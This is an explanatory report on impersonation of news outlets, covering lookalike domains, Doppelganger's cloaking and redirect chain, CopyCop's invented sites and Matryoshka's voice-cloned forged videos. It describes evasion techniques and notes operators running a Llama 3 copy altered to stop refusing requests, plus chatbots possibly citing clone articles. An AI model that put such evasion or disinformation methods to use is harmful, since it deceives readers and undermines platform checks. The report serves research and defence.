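# Impersonation of news outlets in the age of generative AI: measurement, cost and countermeasures

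## What counts as impersonating a news outlet

Impersonating a news outlet means publishing material under the name, address, design or voice of a news organisation that had no part in it, or under the name of one that does not exist. Governments do it to spread propaganda, fraudsters to sell false investments, and some website owners to earn advertising money. The practice is older than generative AI. An American ran a fake Washington Post for clicks in 2014, and a copy of the Belgian newspaper Le Soir appeared during the French presidential campaign of 2017. Text generators, image generators and voice cloning have changed how much labour some parts of a fake take, but have hardly affected others.

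### One fake and its parts

The website washingtonpost.pm looked almost exactly like the site of The Washington Post (washingtonpost.com). FBI agents found six articles on it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), a court filing requesting permission to seize 32 web addresses. The articles carried the name and photograph of a real Post journalist, who had written none of them. The logo, menu and byline all linked to the real Post site, which could reassure a suspicious reader who clicked them. The department attributes the site to Doppelganger, a campaign that Russian companies ran under the direction of the Russian presidential administration.

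The address washingtonpost.pm is a domain name, text that stands in for the numeric address of a computer on the internet. A browser looks up the name in the domain name system and gets back the number. A domain name is structured from right to left. The ending, .pm, is the top-level domain, and "washingtonpost" is a label that a customer picked under it.

Every such name involves three parties. The registry runs the ending, and for .pm this is the French association Afnic. The registrar, here a company called Sarek Oy, sells names under that ending to the public. The registrant is the customer, who rents the name for a year or more and decides which computer it points to. Owning washingtonpost.com doesn't automatically give the Post control over the same name under .pm or any of the hundreds of other endings.

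The operator of a fake site usually rents a server from a hosting company to hold its pages. Investigators traced forward.pw, a copy of the Jewish American outlet Forward in the same campaign, to a virtual server that someone had leased from Hostinger in May 2023 and paid for in cryptocurrency. A fake site also needs a security certificate, a small file that lets the browser encrypt the connection and confirm that it has reached the domain in the address bar. The cheapest kind proves only that the applicant controls the domain. A fake site can therefore have a valid certificate for its misleading domain name, so the padlock in the browser is not evidence that a newspaper runs the site.

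Readers could open a fake article only through its full link. Typing washingtonpost.pm into a browser produced a blank page or an error, and search engines generally did not list the campaign's copies. The operators spread the full links through paid adverts and through comments from fake social media accounts posing as Americans.

Impersonation is a lie about the source, so the article itself can contain true statements, false ones or opinion. One of the six articles argued that support for Ukraine was a mistake and that the Biden administration should make peace and move on, an opinion that real columnists hold. In a planning document, one of the Russian companies advised using "a minimum of fake news and a maximum of realistic information". A fact-checker who goes through such an article claim by claim may find little to mark as false apart from the masthead and the byline.

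### Cloned sites, invented outlets and forged reports

A cloned site imitates a real outlet's web address and design but carries articles the outlet never published. A typical example is washingtonpost.pm.

An invented outlet poses as a news organisation that does not exist. It copies the general look of news, very often local news, without borrowing a particular brand. *Local French media outlets imitated as part of Russian propaganda strategy* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025) describes sites that resemble French regional papers and use AI to slant genuine reports. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, listed 139 of them. An observer of that network, cited by the Ukrainian watchdog Detector Media, also distinguishes the direct cloning of major outlets from the imitation of local style.

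One operation can use both copied and invented outlets. CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites* sorts the domains that the US government seized into copies, such as bild.work for the German tabloid Bild, and sites that match no real outlet, such as levinaigre.net. The US Department of Justice could argue both trademark counterfeiting and money laundering against the copies of American outlets, but only money laundering against the invented ones, because no one holds a trademark on the general look of a small newspaper.

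A forged report is a single fake article, image or video that bears a real outlet's logo, presenter, voice or byline. It doesn't need a website. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) explains that the makers take a smear that readers would ignore if it came from an anonymous account and add a broadcaster's logo and on-screen graphics, and sometimes a reporter's cloned voice.

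Armenian fact-checkers at the Union of Informed Citizens debunked one such video, which bore the logo of the French weekly Le Point and alleged that 70 percent of the members of Armenia's Civil Contract party had applied for French citizenship. The closing credits named two real men as authors, one who writes about health for Le Point and another who edits his videos. Whoever made the fake had apparently reused the ending of a genuine health video, with their names still in it. There was no domain to seize, and Le Point could do little more than say it hadn't published the video.

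The definitions don't always clearly separate clones from invented outlets. Graphika's *Glass Onion*, an investigation of Chinese sites posing as news media, treats newyorkdailynet.com as a spoof of The New York Times, though a reader might as easily think of the Daily News, or of no particular paper. A workable test is to ask which outlet a reader would name after visiting the site, and to classify the site as a clone if that outlet is real.

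### Lookalike addresses

A lookalike domain is a web address that somebody registers so that people will mistake it for another. Most of those that imitate news outlets use one of three techniques.

Typosquatting is registering a misspelling of a known domain name. *Burned After Reading* (2019), a study of an Iran-aligned network by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, gives the example of bloomberq.com, with a q in place of Bloomberg's g. Combosquatting keeps the known name intact and adds a word, as in losangelestimesnet.com and bbcnewsdaily.com, two of the Chinese sites that Graphika mapped. An ending swap changes only the top-level domain. In March 2017, Marion Maréchal-Le Pen, a French member of parliament, shared an article on lesoir.info that called Emmanuel Macron Saudi Arabia's preferred candidate. The real Le Soir is at lesoir.be. The fake page used the newspaper's font and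 layout and falsely credited the news agency AFP, according to Global Voices' *Was Macron's campaign for the French presidency financed by Saudi Arabia* (2017).

Some impersonators replace a letter in the outlet's address with a near-identical one or a character from another alphabet, though this is rarer than ordinary misspelling. Citizen Lab found a copy of the Huffington Post whose address used the Turkish dotless i. The domain name system stores such a name in an encoded form that begins with "xn--", but the browser may display the deceptive version.

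| Fake address | Outlet | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| bloomberq.com | Bloomberg | one letter |
| huffıngtonpost.com | Huffington Post | an i without its dot |
| losangelestimesnet.com | Los Angeles Times | an added "net" |
| lesoir.info | Le Soir | the ending |
| blld.live | Bild | a letter and the ending |

Operators combine these techniques, as the last row shows, and investigators name them differently. Citizen Lab classifies swapped domain endings as typosquatting, while the FBI calls every variety cybersquatting. Comparing counts of "typosquatted" news domains therefore requires checking which techniques each count includes.

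### Hard cases

Parody borrows the same things as a clone and differs only if readers recognise the joke. In *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) deliberately counted satire as disinformation whenever users could not readily recognise it, because satire does mislead people and some operators hide behind an implausible disclaimer in small print. The same rule works for impersonation, but it makes a page's status depend on who is looking at it. A screenshot of an obvious joke can become a forged report once someone shares it without the surrounding page.

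In November 2014, Jestin Coler's company DisInfoMedia registered washingtonpost.com.co, swapping the ending of The Washington Post's address for one that used Colombia's .co. The company ran made-up stories there in a layout resembling the Post's. The Post complained under the policy that governs disputes over such domain names, and the case came before an arbitrator in 2015. A complainant must prove that the domain is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant acquired and used it in bad faith. Coler filed no formal response but agreed to hand the domain over. The arbitrator decided the merits anyway, because such consent lets cybersquatters escape an adverse finding.

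In *WP Company LLC v. Jestin Coler / DisInfoMedia Inc* (2015), the arbitrator at Forum, an arbitration body, found for the Washington Post on all three points, including bad faith. He found bad faith because the site disrupted the Post's business by competing with it through fake news, and because it profited from the confusion by using the stories as clickbait for advertising revenue.

That makes the site a clone under trademark law, but the ruling is limited in two ways. Nobody contested the Post's account, so the arbitrator could accept its reasonable claims as true, and the harm he considered was commercial. The second ground would not have applied to a propagandist who ran the same pages without adverts, though the first might have. A later Forum panel cited the decision when it held that adding "today" to make washingtonposttoday.com did little to reduce the similarity between the names.

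Partisan sites styled as local papers are harder to classify. Hounsel and colleagues classed a partisan site as authentic news if it followed journalistic norms such as naming its authors and maintaining a corrections policy. By that standard, a site with real reporters and an undisclosed donor is a slanted newspaper, even though it may deceive readers about who funds it. An invented outlet is one whose newsroom is made up. Plenty of sites could fall in between, with a real publisher but half their bylines made up, so any total for invented outlets depends on how researchers classify them.

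A false persona is an invented author who publishes in a real outlet. The network that Citizen Lab studied placed 160 articles under invented names on 20 websites, most of which had no tie to the network and accepted contributions from users. More recently, several technology sites deleted articles after they could not establish that the writers existed, according to *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) in the trade publication Press Gazette. Using a false persona does not count as impersonating an outlet, since the outlet did publish the piece, but it can support such impersonation. One Citizen Lab persona wrote a post on BuzzFeed's community pages about Gulf states trying to take the 2022 World Cup from Qatar, citing a fake article in the name of the news site The Local.

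Investment scams count as impersonation when they use a news outlet's name or logo, just as propaganda does. DFRLab's *French prime minister faces onslaught of online attacks* (2024) documents a cryptocurrency scam that used the name of the newspaper Libération, with an article attacking Gabriel Attal, then prime minister, and adverts on Meta's platforms to spread it. A scam that used a broadcaster's logo would also count. But because scams and propaganda have different purposes, a count that combines them is of little use for studying elections.

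Fake news sites made for publicity raise the same difficulty. *Fake Forbes websites and the PR agency offering guaranteed coverage* (Waugh, 2026) reported on imitation Forbes sites full of promotional and AI-generated material. Graphika found that Chinese marketing firms placed clients' press releases on spoofed news domains, and that the likely clients then boasted at home of foreign media coverage.

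### How a news fake differs from phishing

Phishing uses a fake page, usually a copy of a login screen, to steal a password or card number. Security researchers have studied it far more closely than the impersonation of news outlets, and much of what is known about how quickly deceptive websites are found or removed comes from that work. Both rely on lookalike addresses and copied designs, but the harm occurs at a different point.

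A phishing page uses a form to collect data and then sends that data to the thief, so an automated scanner can look for the form and the transfer. Victims may later notice missing money or a locked account, and although many surely never report it, they can tell a bank or an employer that has money at stake.

A cloned news page can deceive people just by being read. Any form fields can be harmless copies, and the links can lead to the real newspaper. A reader whose opinion of Ukraine changes has lost no money and, if the fake worked, does not know there is anything to report. Complaints come from others, such as the journalists and impersonated outlets that exposed many of the articles in Citizen Lab's collection. By then the evidence might be gone, because the operators deleted articles once they had spread and redirected the old links to the genuine site.

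Defences against phishing sites and fake news outlets differ accordingly. Hounsel and colleagues observed in 2020 that the response to disinformation sites relied mostly on user reports, manual analysis and fact-checking, all of which were slow. They proposed a live feed of disinformation sites, like those that already existed for phishing domains. Removal times measured on phishing sites therefore probably understate how long fake news outlets stay online, though this is an inference from how the two defences work, not a measurement.

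### Four quantities

The size of the problem comes down to four quantities: number, detection delay, removal delay and exposure.

Counts of impersonation use different units, so adding them together would be meaningless. NewsGuard counted 906 forged reports between March 2023 and September 2026, according to Novaknown. Graphika counted 43 domains and 37 subdomains. Citizen Lab counted 135 fake articles and 72 domains in a single network.

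Detection delay runs from when a domain is registered, or first used if a study measures from then, to when anyone first lists it as harmful. Removal delay runs from detection until the page or domain stops working. The Coler case gives a rough idea of both. The Post filed its complaint 287 days after washingtonpost.com.co was registered, so it found the site within 287 days at most. The order to transfer the domain came 52 days after the complaint.

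Exposure means that a real person saw the fake, and it is the hardest of the four to measure. NewsGuard reported that five false stories aimed at France drew 55.8 million views over a few months. View counts can include automated accounts and repeat views by the same person, so the number of people who saw the stories could be far smaller. People who see a fake also may not believe it. Citizen Lab documented clicks, retweets and some mainstream press pickup for the Iran-aligned network, but could not tell how much the network had changed anyone's opinion.

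## How a cloned news site reaches readers: the Doppelganger operation

Washingtonpost.pm was one of dozens of lookalike domains that the Doppelganger campaign has used since 2022. Doppelganger is the best-documented operation that clones news sites. Researchers have traced its domains, the FBI has published some of its planning documents, and hackers have stolen correspondence between the contractor that runs it and the Russian presidential administration.

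### Exposure and expansion

EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels non-profit, named the campaign Doppelganger on 27 September 2022. In *Doppelganger*, Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) identified copies of at least 17 news outlets, including Bild, The Guardian, 20 Minutes, the Italian agency Ansa and RBC Ukraine. The operators, active since at least May, had bought dozens of lookalike domains, copied the outlets' designs and added fake articles, videos and polls. Qurium, a digital forensics group that handled the technical side of the investigation, listed more than 50 of the domains in *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*.

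On the same day, Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it had removed the network's accounts and pages. In December 2022 it named two Russian companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, as the operators.

The operators had a working system for cloning newspapers before most people had used an AI text generator. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the operation was exposed.

The operation continued after it was publicly exposed. In June 2023 the French authorities announced that they had found copies of the websites of Le Monde, Le Figaro, Le Parisien and 20 Minutes, along with a fake foreign ministry site that announced a 1.5 percent tax on money transactions to pay for military support to Ukraine. Copies of the Fox News and Washington Post sites followed that summer. By November 2023 the campaign was active in the United States and seven European countries and targeted France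 and Germany most often, according to Recorded Future (2023), a security company that drew on EU DisinfoLab's tracking.

Europe remained the main target into 2024. DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024) describes a particular push before the European Parliament elections that June. The American clones carried messages against Ukraine and the US government. DFRLab calls the September 2024 affidavit the first official US document to describe the full range of Russian tactics aimed at that year's presidential election.

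### The companies and their documents

Social Design Agency and Structura appear to divide the work. According to DomainTools, a company that sells data on domain names, the agency handles strategy, while Structura registers the domains, runs the servers and redirects, and probably measures the traffic. The agency's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, is under American, European and British sanctions, according to NewsGuard's *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation*.

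Independent evidence of state involvement came from the German newsroom CORRECTIV. Bernhard, Hock and Thust (2024), in *Doppelganger*, found that someone had accessed the campaign's accounts at several technical services from a network address belonging to Voentelekom, a telecoms company under the Russian defence ministry. The companies may share an internet connection with the ministry, or a ministry employee may have logged in directly.

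*Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, uses the hacked correspondence to describe the operation from the inside. It reports that the presidential administration set up the team in 2022 under its official Sergei Kiriyenko, with Gambashidze. The team's task was "natively promoting Russian narratives in unfriendly countries". "Natively" presumably means that the message should seem to come from the target country's own press and citizens, as it does on a cloned newspaper site. The team has hundreds of members, including foreign ministry staff and graduates of MGIMO, the ministry's university, who write stories in several languages and pass them off as Western reporting.

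In this description of the operation, AI has a supporting role. Designers make deepfakes, and political strategists use AI to identify each country's most sensitive issues. In May 2024, OpenAI removed accounts that the campaign had been using.

Some assignments were vague. In early June 2024, an operative was asked for material to discredit the Paris Olympics, such as guides on protecting oneself from terrorism and infections. At the end of that month, Russian channels spread a video of a fire in Bobigny with the claim that left-wing protesters had started it after the first round of the French parliamentary elections. The fire had happened before the demonstration, and the local authorities denied the story.

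A contractor has reason to exaggerate when writing to the client that pays it, and one folder in the correspondence shows how. Staff compiled the folder, titled "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group", for the presidential administration. They filled it with reposts of a false story about a yacht for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and with articles debunking that story. Several Republican politicians had repeated the claim, including JD Vance, then a senator.

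The yacht story may not have been Doppelganger's own work. It ran in English on DC Weekly, a site founded by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia, and NewsGuard links Dougan's sites to a separate Russian campaign called Storm-1516. EU DisinfoLab has found Doppelganger's accounts amplifying other operations, so the agency could have taken credit for a story it only helped spread. Lyndell thinks the team has had more failures than successes.

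Besides cloning news sites, the campaign runs a portal under an invented brand, Reliable Recent News (RRN). DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* places RRN at the centre of the network as a store of articles and shared messages. *Revealed* (Cristo, 2026) uses another set of hacked data to show that RRN had approached hundreds of Russia-friendly commentators in the West to take part in its campaigns. An invented outlet can publish real people under their real names, which a clone of Le Monde can hardly do.

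### From post to page

Readers reach the clones mostly through social media posts that link to them indirectly. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by Alethea, an American company that tracks online manipulation, describes four stages: a posted link, a cloaking page, a redirect server and the cloned article. A reader who clicks the link passes through the first three in a moment and probably notices only the article.

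The posted link uses a throwaway domain that looks nothing like a newspaper's, such as climzenante.shop, one of CORRECTIV's examples. The throwaway domain hides the clone's address from the platform's link filter. Facebook eventually blocked links to spiegel.ltd, a copy of Der Spiegel, but that block doesn't cover an unfamiliar .shop address. If the platform blocks that address too, the operators post another. Bernhard and colleagues counted at least 147 such domains that the campaign had used through a single service.

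The cloaking page sorts visitors by their approximate location, which it infers from the network address each browser sends when it requests a page. Visitors who appear to be readers in the target country are sent on towards the fake article, and everyone else sees something harmless. This hides the article from the platform's moderators and automated checks, and often from researchers outside the target country. CORRECTIV found that X's moderators would see only an innocuous website. Cryptocurrency and dating scams use the same technique to get deceptive adverts approved.

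The redirect server then sends each visitor to a particular article. In 2024 the campaign ran this stage on Keitaro, a commercial program from the Estonian company Apliteni. Apliteni said it had not known about this use, and it revoked the licences. The server hides the clone's location from anyone who has found only the earlier links. It also lets the operators replace a lost clone without replacing every post that led to it.

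The cloned article hides who wrote it from the reader. This is the only stage that has to deceive the public, as the earlier ones deceive platforms and investigators. In the October 2026 campaign, the articles carried forged bylines from the news agency AFP and the Israeli news site Walla!.

The chain depends on a few shared components in the middle. Alethea found 16 throwaway domains leading through one cloaking page and one redirect server to three clones. Blocking one throwaway domain breaks a sixteenth of the links, whereas losing the cloaking page would break all of them until the operators found a substitute. Something close to this happened in October 2024. CORRECTIV traced the campaign's cloaking service, Kehr, to a man in southern Ukraine, who said he opposed any propaganda against his country and shut off the account. Most of the campaign's links on X then stopped working.

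The clones may be less hidden than they were. In 2024 search engines generally did not list the campaign's copies, but Alethea reports that Google has already indexed the new articles. It warns that AI chatbots, Grok in particular, might cite them in answers about the elections. Google can index a page only if its crawler can read it, so the cloaking presumably protects the route from the post to the article but leaves the article itself open to at least some other visitors.

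### The campaign of October 2026

The three clones Alethea identified copied Walla! and the French titles Le Parisien and Le Point. The operators aimed them at Israel's election on 27 October, the US midterms on 3 November and the French presidential race of 2027.

More than 50 fake accounts on X, the seed accounts, published the original posts. The operators created these accounts on 6 and 7 September and gave them Western, mostly female names. Some posed as Israelis writing in English and others as French voters. Each account posted once. The posts appeared in three waves between 7 and 9 October, in bursts timed to the second. One post accused the US Senate of antisemitism and linked to a fake Walla! article claiming that 19 Democratic senators wanted sanctions over settlement building. A fake Le Parisien article claimed President Macron had admitted that Europe lost its industrial edge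 when it lost cheap Russian gas.

The Walla! clone was in Hebrew, though much of the message was meant for Americans. Few American readers who clicked could have understood the page, so they must have gotten the message mainly from the English post and its picture. One AI-generated picture showed a Democratic donkey tearing an Israeli flag. The fake articles often reused the image from the post, which helped Alethea match articles to posts.

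More than 1,000 amplifier accounts then spread the seed posts. All the accounts Alethea sampled were created within the same eight and a half hours on 5 October. The amplifiers replied to popular posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts with quote-posts, which embed someone else's post in a new one, and added no text. Alethea calls this "Invisible Ink" because keyword-monitoring tools find no words to match. Each reply drew very few views.

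Alethea estimates that the accounts produced at least 150,000 quote-posts over the three days. This is plausible, because a thousand accounts each posting once every 14 minutes would make about 71 quote-posts a minute, close to the 80 that Alethea measured. At 80 a minute, they would reach 150,000 in about 31 hours. By 10 October, only about 38,000 quote-posts, roughly a quarter of the estimated total, were still visible on the seed posts, because X had suspended many of the accounts. The total counts automated posts, and Alethea found little authentic engagement with any single one.

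### What the swapped endings show

The operators had copied all three outlets before. For at least two of them they kept the outlet's name and picked a new ending.

| Outlet | Real address | Clone in 2024 | Clone in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walla! | walla.co.il | walla.re | walla.ist |
| Le Point | lepoint.fr | lepoint.foo | lepoint.fyi |

The third clone was at leparisien.fans. Changing only the domain ending suits an operation that expects to lose its domains, because the name readers recognise stays the same. Each domain also needs its own complaint, so removing walla.re could not have prevented walla.ist. The campaign did the same with its own portal, moving it from rrn.media to rrn.news after the US seizures of September 2024.

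Repetition also makes the swaps easy to search for. A search for the exact word "lepoint" under every domain ending could have found lepoint.fyi on 12 May 2025, the day it was registered, when it probably still had no content. It and leparisien.fans were registered seven seconds apart, and walla.ist followed 90 minutes later. Alethea takes this as a sign that one operator was buying in bulk, and DomainTools also describes the campaign acquiring domains in batches.

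According to Alethea, the operators then held all three in reserve for 17 months. Someone must have renewed the domains during that time or paid for a longer registration at the start. The operators may have waited because many security filters distrust newly registered domains, though this is a guess. It is also hard to be sure the sites were idle, because a cloaked site in light use can look idle to an outsider.

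The parts of the operation that would be harder to replace were older. The amplifier accounts were two days old when they began posting and the seed accounts were a month old, while the cloned sites had existed for well over a year. X could suspend hundreds of the accounts without taking the sites offline.

### Durable or in decline

Alethea considers the operation durable and sees the danger in its infrastructure, which the operators can reuse through election day and beyond, whatever happens to a particular post. However, NewsGuard's September 2026 report, *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, found that Doppelganger has slowed sharply since 2024, according to Novaknown's summary.

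Both firms sell monitoring services, so both have a commercial interest in finding threats to monitor. NewsGuard's remark about Doppelganger runs against that interest, though the same report describes other Russian campaigns as very active.

The disagreement is partly about dates, because NewsGuard's count ended in September 2026 and the new posts began on 7 October. If the campaign kept three clones in storage in the months before those posts, a count of published fakes would have made it look less active than it was. NewsGuard also acknowledged that its searches were less rigorous in 2025 than in 2026, which could have exaggerated the 2025 slowdown. But it still found Doppelganger much reduced when it searched harder in 2026, so the decline up to September was probably real.

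Reports similarly disagreed in November 2024 about whether the campaign had stopped. CORRECTIV reported that it largely had, after Kehr closed the campaign's account and a German registrar blocked most of the replacement domains. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, concluded that it persisted despite countermeasures. These findings are compatible, because the fake accounts on X were still posting frequently while most of their links led to error pages. Exposure also prompted some accounts to change tactics. Alethea's *Stormkiller* describes how part of the wider Russian network spread fabricated statements attributed to well-known disinformation researchers after the US affidavit appeared.

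Alethea's case that the operation is durable depends on attributing the October campaign to Doppelganger, which it does with high confidence. It bases the attribution on similarities to earlier Doppelganger activity, including the same targeted outlets, the same kind of redirect chain and the same method of amplification. Alethea notes that commercial vendors sell some of the tools involved, including bulk accounts and cloaking. An imitator could have bought these, but would also have had to pick the same targets and copy the empty quote-posts. Doppelganger remains the most likely explanation, but no public evidence about the October campaign is as direct as the defence ministry connection that CORRECTIV found in 2024.

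The organisation has therefore probably survived, but it produces fewer clones. Alethea's three cloned sites are few compared with the more than 50 domains Qurium listed in 2022, even allowing that Qurium was mapping a whole network and Alethea a single burst of activity. State backing also means that a contractor can survive without succeeding. Alaphilippe and colleagues already doubted in 2022, based on the public data then available, that the campaign was succeeding, but the Russian presidential administration kept it going.

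## Invented outlets and forged news reports

A search for "lepoint" under every domain ending can find Doppelganger's next clone of Le Point, but it cannot find invented newspapers or fake videos posted straight to Telegram. Two other Russian campaigns mostly use these methods. Storm-1516 plants stories on the websites of made-up newspapers, and Matryoshka, also called Operation Overload, makes short videos bearing real broadcasters' logos.

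### Storm-1516 and the CopyCop sites

In May 2025 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, published an analysis of 77 operations that Storm-1516 had carried out by 5 March of that year. The campaign seems to aim mainly to discredit the Ukrainian government, probably so that Western countries stop sending aid. It also attacks European leaders, especially around elections. It usually uses videos of varying quality, some deepfaked and some performed by amateur actors. Not all 77 operations were aimed at France. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) lists Ukraine and Western countries in general among the targets.

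The invented news sites that carry many of these stories are known as CopyCop. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as one network. VIGINUM treats them as separate operations that coordinate and sometimes overlap, so its count of operations is a poor guide to the number of CopyCop sites.

Both name John Mark Dougan, the founder of DC Weekly, as a central figure. Recorded Future adds that he very likely has support from a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

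### Filler

A website with a single scandalous article looks suspicious, so the operators surround the article with ordinary news. They take genuine reports from news agencies, newspapers and tabloids, have a language model rewrite them, and publish the results under the invented outlet's name. The American sites also have sections on entertainment, lifestyle and technology.

Published articles sometimes contain leftover text from the model. On 19 February 2025 an article on bayoucity.news included the model's reply to its instructions, so evidently nobody had read the article before it went up. The reply mentioned a request to rewrite a text and format the answer as JSON, a data format that programs can read. Someone copying articles by hand would have no use for JSON, so a script was probably posting the model's output to the site.

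Recorded Future thinks the operators run their own copy of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets anyone download. It thinks they use a version that other people have altered so that it no longer refuses requests. No AI company can shut off a model on Dougan's own server the way OpenAI could close Doppelganger's accounts in 2024. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which may be why stray replies keep appearing in the articles.

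Most of the filler sites may never publish anything but rewritten news. On 29 January 2025, CopyCop's operators registered 35 sites aimed at Americans. By September, Recorded Future had seen only six of them publish an original fabrication or get a mention on social media. The other 29 published only rewritten news. CopyCop sites still build up an archive in the meantime, unlike Doppelganger's spare clones, which apparently sat unused for 17 months.

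### The planted story

*How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* describes a fake news site whose operators created an archive to support one story. The story accused President Macron of links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and it used the name and photograph of a real reporter, Mr Cousin. The operators had already set up 91 fake articles under his name. A suspicious reader who checked the byline would have found what seemed to be a busy journalist, and a web search would have confirmed that he existed.

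CopyCop has also used AI-generated profiles of journalists. A stolen identity is probably more convincing, since an invented reporter has no history outside the fake site. But the real reporter can find out and object.

An invented outlet can also serve as a source for another fake site. On 25 June 2025 the CopyCop site courrierfrance24.fr published an article about the French nuclear company Orano. Two days later a website posing as that of Armenia's Green Party accused Orano of colluding with the US government to bury nuclear waste in an Armenian national park. It cited "French media reports" and linked to the article on courrierfrance24.fr. An Armenian reader who followed the link would have found an apparently independent French source.

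VIGINUM calls this laundering, because a story that passes through foreign media loses its visible connection to the people who made it up. It is the second of three steps in the distribution chain the agency describes. First, throwaway accounts run by the operators, or accounts they have paid, post the story. Foreign media may then repeat it, and finally a wider network of pro-Russian accounts and other Russian campaigns amplifies it. The Macron story took a similar route. A pro-Russian account that Storm-1516 favours for French-speaking audiences reposted it, and accounts that the agency believes were paid spread it further. The site was offline by the end of the day.

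The amplifying accounts can be much older than Doppelganger's, which were two days old when they began posting in October 2026. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) found that the most active account had taken part in 26 Storm-1516 campaigns. The account dates from May 2023 and had published over 373,000 posts by June 2026, more than 325 a day. Of some 43,000 posts from 2026, 93.9 percent were retweets.

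That volume suggests automation, but only 43 of its posts belonged to the 26 campaigns. X would see an account that retweets constantly and occasionally shares posts about Armenia or Ukraine. Those numbers don't show whether anyone paid for the 43 posts.

Coordination is easier to see in the wording. Recorded Future found two pro-Russian influencers sharing articles about Moldova with identical text within 20 minutes. However, some of the amplification costs the operators nothing. EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* notes that Western politicians, especially on the far right, have repeated some of the stories, unwittingly or because the stories suited them.

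### How many invented outlets

CopyCop's operators registered at least 141 new sites posing as French outlets between February and June 2025, according to Recorded Future. Worldwide, the company found at least 200 new sites besides the 94 it had reported in February 2025, before Germany's election, bringing the year's total to about 300.

These figures count web addresses, and an outlet can have more than one. The operators of actualitespourtous.fr, for example, put a second copy at actualitespourtous.fr.expressactus.fr. The registered domain is expressactus.fr, and everything to its left is a subdomain, which the domain's owner can add without registering anything new. If the registry suspended actualitespourtous.fr, the copy would stay online.

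The published list of French sites has about 140 entries, but 37 of them are mirrors of this kind. Excluding them leaves roughly 100 separate domains, which is a better estimate of the number of invented French newspapers. The worldwide figure of 200 also includes mirrors. Someone compiling a blocklist still needs every address.

A search for copied domains would find few of those names. Five contain "france24", the name of a real broadcaster, and one, lepointnumerique.fr, contains the name of the magazine Le Point. Fewer than a fifth refer to a region, as lejournalnormand.fr does. The rest tend to be general, such as chronoinfo.fr, or political, such as francepourlesfrancais.fr ("France for the French").

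CopyCop also sometimes imitates real outlets. On 22 July 2025 its operators registered tvfrance2.fr and used it to imitate the public broadcaster France Télévisions. Two days later the site carried a false report that the French government had sold its stake in the energy company EDF to a Ukrainian deputy prime minister. The operators also invented a fact-checking organisation, Truefact, with pages in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Several of its pages still had the masthead "The World Times" from the website template.

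### Matryoshka and the cloned voices

Matryoshka, which hardly needs websites, posts around a dozen low-quality fake videos a day on X and Telegram, according to Novaknown, while Storm-1516 makes fewer and more elaborate fakes. A typical Matryoshka video puts a real outlet's logo on footage from elsewhere, and a narrator makes the false claim.

The narrator of a forged news report increasingly sounds like someone who works at the outlet being impersonated. Voice-cloning software picks out what makes a recorded voice recognisable, such as its pitch, timbre and rhythm, and can then read any text aloud in that voice. Reporters' voices are easy to clone because their employers publish hours of clear recordings of them, usually with their names attached.

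In January 2026 the European broadcaster Euronews reported that someone had impersonated its journalists in fake videos. One video blamed a Ukrainian refugee for a fire in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana, but its picture showed a 2019 explosion in Poland. Another blamed spending on refugees for a shortage of pension money. The videos spread through a Telegram channel with 34,861 subscribers.

The graphics in that first video make it look like Euronews, the familiar voice makes it sound like a particular person's reporting, and the photograph serves as evidence. A viewer could trace the photograph to the Polish explosion with an image search, but no comparable search exists for the voice. A viewer who recognised the voice would have more reason to believe the video, and only Euronews or the reporter could say with certainty that the recording was false.

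Novaknown does not name a campaign behind the January videos, but Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, attributed a similar fake from July to Matryoshka. The fake imitated the Euronews programme *Europe Today* and used an AI-generated voice to claim that 11 million dollars had gone to President Zelensky's parents.

Some forgeries also imitate a journalist's manner. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja już wybrała prezydenta Francji* (2026) describes a video under the name of the French outlet Blast. It featured the political journalist Salomé Saqué and Edwy Plenel, who founded a different outlet, Mediapart. Their voices, style and behaviour seemed authentic.

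Matryoshka also imitates organisations that are not news outlets, so a count of its videos includes more than forged news reports. NewsGuard's *Russia’s Latest Target* reports that the campaign began making videos in NewsGuard's style after the company reported on the campaign's false claims about Moldova. NewsGuard had already recorded 75 other victims, including the FBI, Microsoft, VIGINUM and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders.

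### NewsGuard's count

NewsGuard counted 906 forged news reports in its September 2026 report, the largest published count. The forgeries date back to March 2023 and bear the names of 163 outlets in 21 countries. Novaknown lists the brands that appeared most often.

| Name on the fake | Forged reports |
|---|---|
| Euronews | 82 |
| Libération | 39 |
| BFM | 35 |
| France 24 | 34 |
| BBC | 30 |
| Deutsche Welle | 28 |
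| Le Parisien | 28 |
| NewsGuard | 25 |
| Politico | 22 |
| CNN | 22 |

Euronews accounts for one fake in eleven, perhaps because it broadcasts in many languages and a forged clip can be reused across Europe. The average outlet has between five and six fakes. The Washington Post, whose website Doppelganger cloned, has only five. The fakes also imitate small titles such as the Yorkshire Post and the French regional paper La Montagne.

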